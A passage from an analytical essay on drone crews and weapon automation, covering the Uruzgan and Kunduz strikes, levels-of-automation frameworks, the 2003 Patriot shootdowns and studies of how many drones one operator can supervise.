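Their complaint is easier to assess if we separate two things the link lets distant people do: watch the video and steer the camera. Any number of people can watch the same video without taking it from one another, but the camera can look at only one place at a time. A general who only watches leaves the crew's capability set intact, but when he directs the camera, he gains exactly the options that the crew loses. However, watching tempts people to steer, and a colonel's question about a parked truck may be enough to make a captain turn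 the camera toward it.

A general may also have good reason to narrow a crew's options. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, told his commanders to limit air strikes that were likely to kill civilians. *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory on his website Geographical Imaginations, reports that over the next twelve months civilian casualties attributed to American and allied forces fell by 28 per cent and deaths from air strikes fell by more than 33 per cent. Other things changed in the war that year, so the order may not explain the whole fall. An air commander of the time thought that McChrystal's forceful daily dealings with his commanders had mattered more than the written order, which is a point in favour of an active chain of command. Blair and Helms could accept this, since McChrystal limited the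 use of force without restricting the cameras.

They could also cite an air strike near Kunduz two months after the order. A German commander wanted two American F-15s to bomb two hijacked fuel tankers stuck on a sandbank. The pilots saw crowds of people on their screens and proposed a show of force to scatter them first. The commander overruled them by declaring that troops were in contact with the enemy, although his garrison was 10 kilometres away and no other coalition troops were in the area. Estimates of civilian deaths range from 60 to more than 140. If the pilots' judgment had carried more weight, many of those people would probably have lived.

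### The Uruzgan strike

Less than six months later, a Predator crew strongly influenced a strike that also ended in disaster. On 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops were operating in the village of Khod in Uruzgan province when three vehicles came down through the mountains. According to *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011), Americans tracked the convoy for more than four hours, trying to decide whether it was friend or foe. The Predator's pilot and sensor operator watched from Nevada, and video analysts watched from Florida. An AC-130 gunship crew was overhead for part of the time, and the special forces were on the ground nearby.

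Two Army helicopters then fired on the vehicles, which carried only civilians. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured among more than 30 people.

Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the Army, found that the ground force commander believed the vehicles held insurgents trying to outflank him and reinforce the fighters in his area. The commander waited several hours before acting, but he did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were heading. The Predator crew gave him inaccurate reports and, in the words of U.S. Forces Afghanistan, "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. The command posts above him failed to analyse the situation or to give him the evidence that the vehicles were no threat. The investigation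 also established that observers had seen two children among the vehicles before the strike, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*.

The case against the crew rests largely on a transcript of its conversations. One of McHale's investigators went through it with the crew's squadron commander and pointed to 19 passages that seemed to show a predisposition to confirm the convoy as a target. The investigator said the crew had altered the analysts' assessments in 13 places to fit that predisposition. McHale concluded that a "desire to go kinetic", meaning to use lethal force, had distorted what the crew told the ground commander.

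The squadron commander replied that the crew had kept such talk to the intercom and that the pilot's radio reports were sound. He also said that the air controller with the special forces, who spoke to the pilot by radio, had been leaning toward a strike from the moment the crew arrived. Gregory, who worked through the released file, finds merit in both accounts. Other people had already interpreted the convoy as a threat, and the crew enthusiastically reinforced that interpretation.

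The released file lacks the sensor operator's testimony, the video from the aircraft and most of the text messages between the units. Witnesses contradicted one another, and all of them knew when they testified that the dead were civilians. But McHale's central findings, that the crew's reports were inaccurate and that the command posts did not correct them, do not depend on reading the crew's motives correctly.

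Blair and Helms, writing three years later, do not discuss the strike, but their proposals can be compared with it. The crew already controlled the camera, so more control over the sensors would have changed little. The crew also had analysts assigned to support it, and better training in how to use them might have helped, because their caution frustrated the crew. One analyst, a contractor, told investigators that she had to be completely sure of an assessment before she made it, partly because a complaint from the Air Force would go to her employer. Her reluctance to commit was a sign of how uncertain the picture was, and a crew that understood this could have passed the uncertainty on.

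The second proposal, that ground commanders should pass on their intent, might have made things worse. According to the squadron commander, the controller conveyed an intention to strike almost at once, and this influenced how the crew interpreted everything they saw afterward. A crew needs to know what the soldiers below are worried about. But a crew that knows what the soldiers expect to find may think they see it, and a ground commander who then hears his own suspicion repeated from the air can easily mistake it for independent confirmation.

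This case also poses a problem for the rule about links. The error passed between the pilot and the controller, who were working side by side in the same operation. Blair and Helms think that kind of link is nearly always beneficial. The chain of command failed by contributing too little. An officer in a command post who asked how anybody knew the passengers were fighters would have been interfering from above, but he might have saved their lives. McChrystal evidently also held the command posts responsible, since the four officers he reprimanded included senior leaders at battalion and brigade level.

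Giving the crew more freedom to use force would have been dangerous. The ground commander had to clear the helicopters to fire, so the crew did not decide on the strike. If the crew had held that authority as well as the beliefs McHale attributed to it, the attack might have come sooner.

Freedom to voice doubt is different, and Kunduz shows that it can be valuable. But the Predator crew over Uruzgan already had that freedom. Reporting that the vehicles might be carrying families was within its capability set throughout the morning. Blair and Helms's argument also assumes that crews with more options will choose well among them, and Uruzgan is a reason not to take that for granted. They come close to admitting this when they write that there is no excuse for watching a target for hours without gaining awareness of the coming operation. They also say that sharp sensors and long endurance let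 a Predator build its own awareness of the ground. Those are characteristics of the equipment. Over Uruzgan they provided video and hours to watch it, but the people using the aircraft had to work out who was in the vehicles.

The strike also gives some support to Blair and Helms's diagnosis. If the squadron commander was right about the controller, the crew behaved much as it would under the cybernetic view, supplying confirmation to a process that was already heading toward an attack. This one incident doesn't show whether a crew that thought of the mission as its own would have asked more questions or been even keener to take part.

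### Whose capability, and at whose cost

Almost any machine extends somebody, as the steam hammer in the John Henry story does, so a critic could object that the word "extension" is empty until we know whose capability grows. Sen's formula partly answers this objection because applying it requires naming a person. In the full notation, Q, F and X all carry a subscript for the individual. In the example of the two crews, we can then say precisely that remote steering shrinks the crew's capability and enlarges the general's. Both claims are true, and each is more informative than saying that the aircraft extends human beings in general.

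But naming the person does not show which functionings matter. Sen deliberately left this open, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* notes that this under-theorization has drawn criticism. Clark, in *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, used a survey of ordinary people in South Africa to argue that the lines between goods, functionings and satisfaction are also less robust than Sen implies. The same problem arises in a drone crew's work, where live video is a good when the Air Force buys the equipment that provides it, but a result when headquarters counts the hours. An organisation that confuses the two may assume that it has gained awareness because it has bought cameras.

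Harm to other people is harder to fit into the capabilities view. Sen designed his theory to judge how well a person's own life is going, where having more options is usually good. But an armed crew with more options has more ways to kill. Under the formula, a mistaken strike is just one more thing the crew could do, and rejecting it requires a separate judgment of value. Blair and Helms make such a judgment when they locate honour in completing the mission and bringing friends home alive without compromising the values for which the force fights. This rules out treating the crew's freedom as an end in itself.

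Their account of who benefits is incomplete. They point out, fairly, that almost all the lives Predators and Reapers saved were those of ground troops. At Khod the aircraft extended the reach of a ground commander who wanted to protect his men from a force he believed was coming. By Gregory's account, the people in the vehicles included men looking for work in Iran, students returning to university, shopkeepers buying stock and families on their way to medical appointments. Earning a living, studying and recovering from illness are functionings in Sen's sense, and the strike ended them for up to 23 people.

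## Dividing work between pilot and automation

Engineers usually settle many of a crew's options years before a headquarters can take them away, by choosing which tasks to give the computer and which to give the pilot. They call this function allocation. Since the 1950s they have used lists, roles and numbered levels to do it, and they can use all of these without asking who sets the goals.

### From a list to a scale

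In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, compared what people and machines each do better. The comparison became known as the Fitts list, after the psychologist Paul Fitts. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces a version in which machines are better at speed, power, consistency and exact recall, while people are better at inductive reasoning, judgment and coping with variation. A designer who follows the list gives each task to whichever does it better.

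This works for many single tasks. A computer can hold a heading for hours, while Cummings notes that people find it very hard to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes. But the comparison goes out of date as machines improve. The list rates machines as poor at recognising patterns, a claim few engineers would now make without qualification. Fitts's approach also assumes that a designer can remove one task without disturbing the others. Critics complain that it gives engineers a possibly mistaken justification for replacing people. Cummings adds that many control engineers see the human as "a mere disturbance" to design out of the system.

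Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started from a different problem. *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army report (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), describes his interest in spacecraft so distant that signals took minutes or hours to arrive. Nobody on Earth could steer such a craft directly, so he proposed dividing control between the ground and the vehicle. The fast control loops of a satellite-controlled drone run on board the aircraft for the same reason. Sheridan called the general arrangement supervisory control, in which a person gives occasional commands to a computer and the computer runs the continuous loop.

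He gave the supervisor five roles: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. A pilot who sends an uncrewed aircraft to search a valley plans the search and teaches the computer by entering the route and what to look for. The pilot then monitors the flight, intervenes if the aircraft heads into a storm, and learns something that will improve the next plan. These roles help show who in an organisation has discretion. If a headquarters plans the search and a software team teaches the computer, the crew only monitors and intervenes, and its job looks much like the one Blair and Helms call cybernetic.

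In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of ten levels of automation. The right-hand column below applies it to a pilot attacking a ground target.

| Level | What the computer does | In the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The pilot chooses the target and weapon and fires |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | It lists every target with every suitable weapon |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists the best three pairings |
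| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends one missile for one truck |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It fires when the pilot consents |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It fires after a countdown unless the pilot stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It fires and reports the shot |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It fires and reports if the pilot enquires |
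| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It fires and may or may not report |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It fights without the pilot |

A distracted pilot who does nothing prevents the shot at level 5 but allows it at level 6. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the pilot sees, while levels 7 to 9 differ in what the pilot finds out afterward. A pilot at level 7 therefore knows more than one at level 8 but has no more control over the shot.

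A single scale also suggests that each increase in automation must reduce human control. Pete Conrad's approach to the Moon is a counterexample, because the computer's steering left him free to choose the landing site. Cummings defends the levels because they gave engineers a language for comparing designs, but she writes that their inventors never meant them as rigid design criteria. Other researchers dislike dividing work into fixed shares and prefer to design person and machine as teammates.

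### One attack in four stages

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation. A single attack can therefore be highly automated in one stage and almost manual in another.

| Stage | With little automation | With much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The pilot steers the camera along a road | The computer searches the valley and follows whatever moves |
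| Analysing it | The pilot works out that a truck is carrying rockets | The computer labels the truck a rocket launcher |
| Deciding | The pilot chooses whether to attack, and with what | The computer chooses the target and weapon |
| Acting | The pilot marks the truck with a laser and releases the missile | The computer releases the missile and guides it |

Suppose a designer automates everything except the decision, which stays at level 5. The computer searches the valley, finds a truck, labels it a rocket launcher and proposes a missile, and the pilot consents. The pilot formally made the decision, but decided only whether to attack a rocket launcher, because the computer had already classified the truck as one. To question that classification, the pilot would need the original pictures, some time and preferably another source of information.

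Now suppose the pilot searches the valley and identifies the truck, and the computer then fires at anything the pilot has labelled a launcher. This design scores much higher on the scale at the deciding stage, yet the pilot's judgment determines what the missile hits. Having a person do the analysis can therefore protect people on the ground better than having a person make the decision.

The 2000 model leaves the designer to pick a level of automation for each stage. Parasuraman and his colleagues proposed that the designer consider how reliable the automation is, how much harm a failure would do, and how the division of work would affect the operator's workload, understanding, skill and tendency to trust the machine too much. As Hawley and colleagues summarise the argument, active human involvement may be worth keeping even where full automation would in theory perform better.

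### The job that is left over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a division of work meant to help the operator can leave them with a worse job. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer did not know how to automate, which may not add up to a sensible job. These tasks are usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

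Taking over from automation requires skills that fade with disuse. Bainbridge singles out the strength and timing of corrections, which in the crossover model determine whether a pilot steadies an aircraft or makes it oscillate. A former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore make the process oscillate after taking over. People also tend to take over when something has gone wrong and the work is harder than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She also reports a concern that the automation of her day relied on the skills of people who had once done the work by hand, and that their successors would lack those skills.

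The operator also needs situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. This awareness takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators in process plants may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant is doing. A pilot whose autopilot suddenly disconnects has no such time to prepare. The automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

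Most people cannot keep watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cites laboratory research in which highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. And if a designer installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no good standard for judging those decisions, so Bainbridge calls monitoring them an "impossible task".

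Parasuraman and his co-authors write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They reject the belief behind such designs that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. For example, a pilot who no longer aims the weapon now has to check the system that does.

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, and some of her evidence from aviation favours automation. In one study she cites, pilots with an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal weather, presumably because the autopilot was handling it, but they planned more during emergencies with the aircraft itself. The researchers suggested that the autopilot had freed the pilots to think about other things. Another study found that people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. So automation can help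 an overloaded pilot, and the job it leaves to the operator is worst when there is too little to do.

### What experiments have found

If Bainbridge is right, more automation should improve performance in routine operation and worsen it when the automation fails. Linda Onnasch and colleagues found this pattern in a 2014 meta-analysis of earlier experiments. They also found that situation awareness declined as automation increased. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

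Jamieson and Skraaning did not find this trade-off when they studied operators in realistic control rooms. In a reply to David Kaber, who had reviewed the same dispute, they agree with him that the usual models "may not be descriptive of operator behavior in complex systems". They want research to move away from constrained, artificial situations.

The laboratory and control-room results may disagree for several reasons. A laboratory volunteer may have one display, brief training and no colleagues, while a control-room operator has procedures, alarms and years of experience that could reduce the effects of a failure. Operators in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, which may make their performance look better than it would in normal work. The control-room results do not rule out Bainbridge's problems, but they make it unsafe to predict from the level of automation alone how a trained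 crew will cope with a failure.

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested a division very close to the attack described above. Twelve pilots, with an average of 1,183 flying hours, sat in a single-seat simulator. They had to steer along a path on the display, reset lights and gauges that strayed from normal, and attack targets on the ground. The targets were cubes, spheres and pyramids, and each shape required its own weapon. The pilots always steered and watched the gauges by hand, but Hancock varied who did the targeting:

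- In the manual condition, the pilot found and identified the target, chose the weapon and fired.
- With partial automation, the computer found the target and selected the weapon, and the pilot checked the choice and fired.
- With full automation, the computer did all of it, and the pilot had to report afterward how many targets it had correctly destroyed.

The pilots steered most accurately with full automation, less accurately with partial automation and least accurately by hand. But they responded to the gauges faster with partial automation (3.28 seconds on average) than with full automation (3.81 seconds), though neither time differed significantly from manual performance. Hancock suggests that the pilots kept looking at the centre of the display under full automation because the computer now controlled the trigger and might fire while their attention was elsewhere.

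Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release, but his results only modestly support this. Performance was better with partial automation on one measure and with full automation on the other. Both differences only just reached statistical significance, and he admits it is hard to say how much steering error a faster response is worth. The pilots reported no difference in workload, although he had expected full automation to feel more demanding.

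A better argument is that requiring the pilot's consent leaves time to correct the computer's mistakes. He had the computer select the wrong weapon for the last target of each automated run. With full automation, the pilots noticed on all but one occasion, but only after the computer had fired. The runs lasted only six minutes, with a target about once a minute and a warning that questions would follow, so they cannot show how well pilots would watch for a rare fault over several hours.

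### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, put crews in that position during the invasion of Iraq. John Hawley, lead author of the 2005 Army report, had worked on the system since the late 1970s and gives its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is level 6. In both modes, the radar detects and classifies objects. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

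The logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks near-autonomy was reasonable for that mission. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where objects are much easier to misidentify. His early studies indicated that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told units in its guidance not to use the mode.

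That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to work through each engagement, so the crews switched to automatic mode. Despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, the Army came home very confident in the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on the automatic mode, but his conversations with the people who developed the system and its training had no effect. The Army then used less experienced Patriot crews and gave them less training.

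In 2003 the Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado returning over friendly forces as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed a unit to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and the unit fired. Commanders then wanted an additional check before any further shot. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

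Later in the invasion, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's control post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker to find the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F-18 instead.

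The two shoot-downs killed three airmen, two in the Tornado and one in the F-18. Hawley counts them as two of 11 engagements in that war.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bainbridge had explained twenty years earlier why nobody could rely on such vigilance.

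The training had not prepared crews for that minute either. Boards of inquiry criticised the air defence branch for practices that "emphasize rote drills rather than high-level judgment". According to Hawley and colleagues, trainees learned facts about air defence in a classroom and then learned in a simulator which buttons to press, but had little practice at the step in between, working out what to do. A crew trained to respond to a certain symbol will do so even when the symbol is wrong.

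The F-18 case is especially strong evidence against treating a human in the loop as a sufficient safeguard, because commanders had deliberately put one there. With the launchers on standby, the system could not fire until a person acted. The person who did so either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure, so he did not realise that he was making the decision to fire. The false track was also an error at the analysis stage, which the safeguard at the decision stage did not expose. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F-18.

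The Army's inquiry recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile after launch, when the board said enough evidence was available. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted, since both crews did what their training and commanders had taught them to do. Even if the board was right about the evidence, it expected one officer to abort a shot he had not meant to order.

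American policy already required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the phrase. Hawley writes that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the control station. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode. The problem extends beyond the Patriot. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines the Patriot cases alongside three airliners shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020.

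After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. That prevented further mistakes but practically removed Patriot from the war, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask permission. The Army later added more oversight of engagement decisions and taught operators to question the system's classifications, but it did not make their training much longer. Hawley is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this job.

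Hollnagel and Dekker apply Bainbridge's idea to her own profession in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024). They argue that the profession's usual remedies, including training and procedures, can increase the problems they are supposed to reduce. The standby order fits that description because it gave the ordinary word "ready" a second, lethal meaning.

### Authority that the pilot sets in advance

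Patriot's operators had a nearly all-or-nothing choice about how much authority to give the machine. Once they selected automatic, they could influence an engagement at only a few points. Around 2000, R. M. Taylor and other British defence researchers developed a finer-grained arrangement for a fast jet in the Cognitive Cockpit project.

In Taylor's scheme, the pilot sets the computer's level of authority separately for each task, normally while planning the mission, and can change it in flight. At the lowest setting, the computer does nothing. At successively higher settings, it gives advice when the pilot asks, gives advice without being asked, acts with the pilot's authorisation, and acts unless the pilot revokes the action. At the highest setting, it simply carries out the task. When attacking a ground target, a pilot might let the computer release decoys against incoming missiles by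 itself, have it suggest routes, and require explicit consent before it releases a weapon.

The pilot makes these choices on the ground, with time to think, and so keeps Sheridan's roles of planning and teaching as well as monitoring. This is close to what Blair and Helms want for an aircraft commander. The settings matter because they express the pilot's intent, and when the machine acts independently in a busy moment, it does so with the pilot's prior permission.

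The weak point of this arrangement is that the pilot must remember how each task is set. The tactical director in 2003 lost track of a single mode, and a pilot with a dozen tasks at different levels of automation has many more settings to track. Bainbridge insists that a person must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the pair will have the same problems as a human team with no clear division of responsibility. A pilot may also set a level in advance for conditions that have changed by the time it is used.

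Engineers have tried letting the computer adjust the division instead. In one experiment that Bainbridge describes, the computer took over decisions when one other task was waiting if the operator was controlling manually, or when three were waiting if an autopilot was helping. Hawley and colleagues cite a study in which a similar adaptive division led to better performance than a fixed one. But people do not always want help when designers expect them to. An observer of another system found that operators let the computer do most of the work when things were quiet and overrode it much more often when they were busy. A computer that takes over when it calculates that the pilot is overloaded also removes the choice that Taylor's scheme was meant to protect.

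### Whether a level reveals the view

We cannot tell from the level of automation alone which of Blair and Helms's views a design embodies. A pilot who consents to each shot works at level 5, but the same software may fit either view. If the pilot chose the arrangement, can examine the target and is free to refuse, the computer enlarges what the pilot can do. If a headquarters expects a steady rate of consent and the pilot sees only a label and a button, the pilot is a component that the rules require.

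High levels of automation are just as ambiguous. A system that automatically pulls an unconscious pilot out of a dive acts without approval, but it serves a purpose the pilot clearly has. Patriot's automatic mode gave the crew more formal power, since they could veto a shot, but they had little practical ability to do so. Only level 10, the top of the scale, rules much out. The operator has no say at that level, so any capability the machine extends must belong to someone else, such as the commander who sent it.

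Training can change how pilots view automation without changing the cockpit or its level of automation. Steve Green, the airline pilot who quoted Blair and Helms in Air Facts Journal, remembers instructors drawing an aircraft's air-conditioning unit on the board piece by piece so that new flight engineers would understand what their gauges showed. As automation took over the aircraft's systems, courses taught less about how those systems worked. Green argues that airlines now mostly teach automation from the cybernetic view, as a sequence of correct inputs. He would begin with how the crew wants to fly the aircraft, then show how the automation can help and how to continue with the same plan if part of the automation fails.

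A reader, Mac McClellan, noted that fatal airline accidents in the United States had become far rarer since 2001, and asked why the airmen of the past had crashed so often if they were so good. Green credited safety reporting programmes, more survivable aircraft and several automatic aids, including systems that warn of collisions or keep an aircraft within its limits. This is a fair answer, but it means the accident record cannot support his case for changing the training. The record does not count against his case either, because it does not compare pilots who learned the same automation in the two ways.

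## One crew directing many aircraft

Blair and Helms open their paper with an imagined raid, which is the paper's most ambitious example of extending the reach of a few people. As a stealth bomber, Saber 01, crosses the front line toward enemy air defences, seven small combat drones join its formation. Air battle managers hand the drones' data links to one crew member, the combat systems operator, who brings the drones closer when the enemy starts jamming. The crew then locates a missile site and releases hundreds of tiny aircraft to overwhelm it.

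Blair and Helms think one person could direct several aircraft by learning to "demand" effects rather than "command" actions. The operator might ask for a constant watch on a road, for example, instead of sending each aircraft a heading, an altitude and a direction for its camera. Software would then work out which aircraft should go where and when each has to leave for fuel. This moves the person to an outer control loop, much as the Apollo commander moved the landing site and let the computer steer. Blair and Helms think directing several aircraft this way makes sense only if it increases intelligence collection without weakening the crew's ability to strike. Whether it does depends on how much attention each aircraft still needs.

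### Neglect time and waiting time

A person's span of control is the number of machines they can direct adequately at the same time. Robotics researchers devised a simple estimate of it for ground robots, and Cummings and Mitchell (2008) extended the estimate to drones in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. The estimate uses two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long an aircraft can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring the performance back up.

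Suppose that NT is 180 seconds and IT is 30 seconds. After helping one aircraft, the operator has 180 seconds before it needs help again, which is enough time for six others:

number of aircraft = NT/IT + 1 = 180/30 + 1 = 7

That happens to be the size of Saber 01's escort. But the operator can reach seven only if the aircraft need help strictly in turn and the operator notices each one immediately. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add a waiting time, WT, for an aircraft that needs help while the operator is busy with another or has not noticed the problem:

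number of aircraft = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With 30 seconds of waiting, the answer drops to 180/60 + 1 = 4.

Better automation usually lengthens the neglect time. If new software doubles NT to 360 seconds and nothing else changes, the operator can handle seven aircraft again. However, an operator who has ignored an aircraft for six minutes may take longer to notice that it needs help and to remember what it was doing. If IT and WT also double, to 60 seconds each, the operator can handle only four aircraft, the same number as before the new software.

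The formula uses a fixed waiting time, but waiting grows with the number of aircraft because several can need help at once. The table uses a standard queueing model to estimate roughly how much it grows. The model keeps the averages of 180 and 30 seconds, but aircraft need help at random moments and some problems take longer than others.

| Aircraft | Time the operator is busy | Average wait before help starts |
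|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 16 seconds |
| 5 | 64% | 25 seconds |
| 6 | 74% | 35 seconds |
| 7 | 81% | 48 seconds |

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In this example, the operator passes that point when the sixth aircraft is added. The table also shows why a span measured with one number of aircraft may not apply to another. The formula gives a span of 4.9 using the 16-second wait for four aircraft, but 3.3 using the 48-second wait for seven.

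Cummings and Mitchell offer their formula as an upper limit, not a prediction. It assumes identical aircraft that work independently, so it does not fit a swarm whose members divide a task among themselves. It also treats all waiting alike, although a half-minute wait hardly matters for a drone circling over empty desert and is far too long for one with a missile coming toward it.

### Four drones in a simulator

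To measure how long drones wait, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people to each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Nine were officers or officer cadets, and nine had some experience as pilots. The drones flew planned routes by themselves. The operators sent them around new threats, adjusted attack times and answered questions from a simulated superior. Each person did two half-hour runs, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

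The experimenters divided the operators into four groups of three and gave each group a different kind of help:

- The first group had a table of times and targets.
- The second had the same information as a graphical timeline.
- The third had the timeline, warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them.
- The fourth had the timeline and a computer that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

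Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed attention caused 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier runs and 72 per cent in the harder ones. Some operators forgot to order an attack and left a drone circling, and others let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to turn it away. Unnoticed problems caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone.

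The group that received suggestions had particular trouble in the harder runs. The suggestions drew its members' attention to the schedule. They spent their free moments trying to remove the busy periods that the computer predicted, sometimes creating a new conflict when they solved another, and they lost track of the drones.

When Cummings and Mitchell included the time drones spend waiting for the operator, their estimates of how many drones one person could direct fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the kind of automated help. The estimate fell least for the group whose computer fired automatically. Each group had only three people, too few to rank the four designs reliably, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from such a small sample. The finding about unnoticed problems is better supported because it held across the designs and at both levels of difficulty.

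The veto design also shows a weakness in any estimate based on time. A computer that can fire without permission takes up less of the operator's time, so the formula gives a larger span. But an operator who looks away from a drone for 30 seconds has let it shoot by default. A designer can always raise the span by removing the need for permission, and the result will look like an improvement even though the operator has lost a decision.

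### One pilot and several Predators

Before that experiment was published, the Air Force had tried giving one pilot several real aircraft to control. The U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* reports that in September 2005, testers had one pilot fly two Predators over southern Nevada for two days and then four for another two days. The plan was for the pilot to use one aircraft to engage a target while the other three stayed nearby on standby. Each Predator still had its own sensor operator to run the camera, so four aircraft needed five people instead of eight.

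The system became operational in March 2006 and supported the war in Iraq, according to *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006). By July the pilots of the 15th Reconnaissance Squadron had gone from flying one aircraft to three, learning on real missions, and the squadron expected them to reach four by January 2007. Lieutenant Colonel Kenneth Gates, its director of operations, said the system let the squadron fly more sorties per pilot and per ground station. The test pilots liked the new station, but neither of these official accounts includes figures for workload, missed events or errors.

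Gates measures success by sorties per pilot, which is close to the measure Blair and Helms complain about, a headquarters' count of surveillance hours. Sorties per pilot will rise whether the pilot directs four aircraft well or barely keeps up with them.

It did not become normal for one crew to direct several aircraft. In May 2009 the Air Force's chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, said he wanted pilots to fly more than one aircraft at a time. SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants* (2009) adds that the service was then flying each Predator with one crew from one ground station.

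*Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, a master's thesis from the Air Force Institute of Technology (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011), suggests why it was hard to go further. McGrogan and Schneider built a computer model of a Predator pilot's tasks that adds up the demands of all the tasks under way at a given moment, and they checked it with serving drone pilots. Based on the pilots' comments, they set a score of 60 as the level above which performance may suffer over long periods.

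With one or two aircraft on quiet missions, the simulated pilot's score stayed below 25 for 91 per cent of the time. With four aircraft on quiet missions, it was above 60 for 21 per cent of the time. When McGrogan and Schneider added dynamic events, the score regularly went above 100, which they considered unmanageable. This fits the 2005 plan, which kept three of the four Predators on standby. One pilot can look after four aircraft if no more than one is busy at a time, but the pilot cannot control when people on the ground move, so several aircraft may need attention at once.

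Overlapping tasks and communication drove the highest scores in the model. Better autopilots would do little to reduce communication, because that work comes from other people. Soldiers, analysts and controllers make requests of each aircraft's crew, so a pilot with four aircraft may have to keep four conversations separate. Blair and Helms propose more help from analysts and joint planning with ground commanders. Both would add communication for each aircraft, so they would probably reduce the number of aircraft one crew can handle.

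A lasting shortage of crews gave the Air Force reason to return to the idea. The US Government Accountability Office report *Military Personnel* found shortages of both drone pilots and sensor operators. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in December 2023 a special operations crew used a new set of controls to fly three Reapers at once for about 30 minutes. Ordinary ground stations handled the takeoffs and landings. The crew also showed that it could launch and control small drones from a Reaper.

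Cannon Air Force Base's *Understanding AFSOC's Adaptive Airborne Enterprise* describes the five-phase plan that included that test. In the first phase, the special operations command replaces its fixed control stations, and in the second it wants one crew to fly several Reapers. A month after the test, MilitaryLeak (2024) still described one crew per aircraft as the status quo. The December flight showed that the controls worked with three aircraft, but a half-hour flight could not show how a crew would cope if two of the aircraft detected something on the same night.

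### Drone wingmen in 2026

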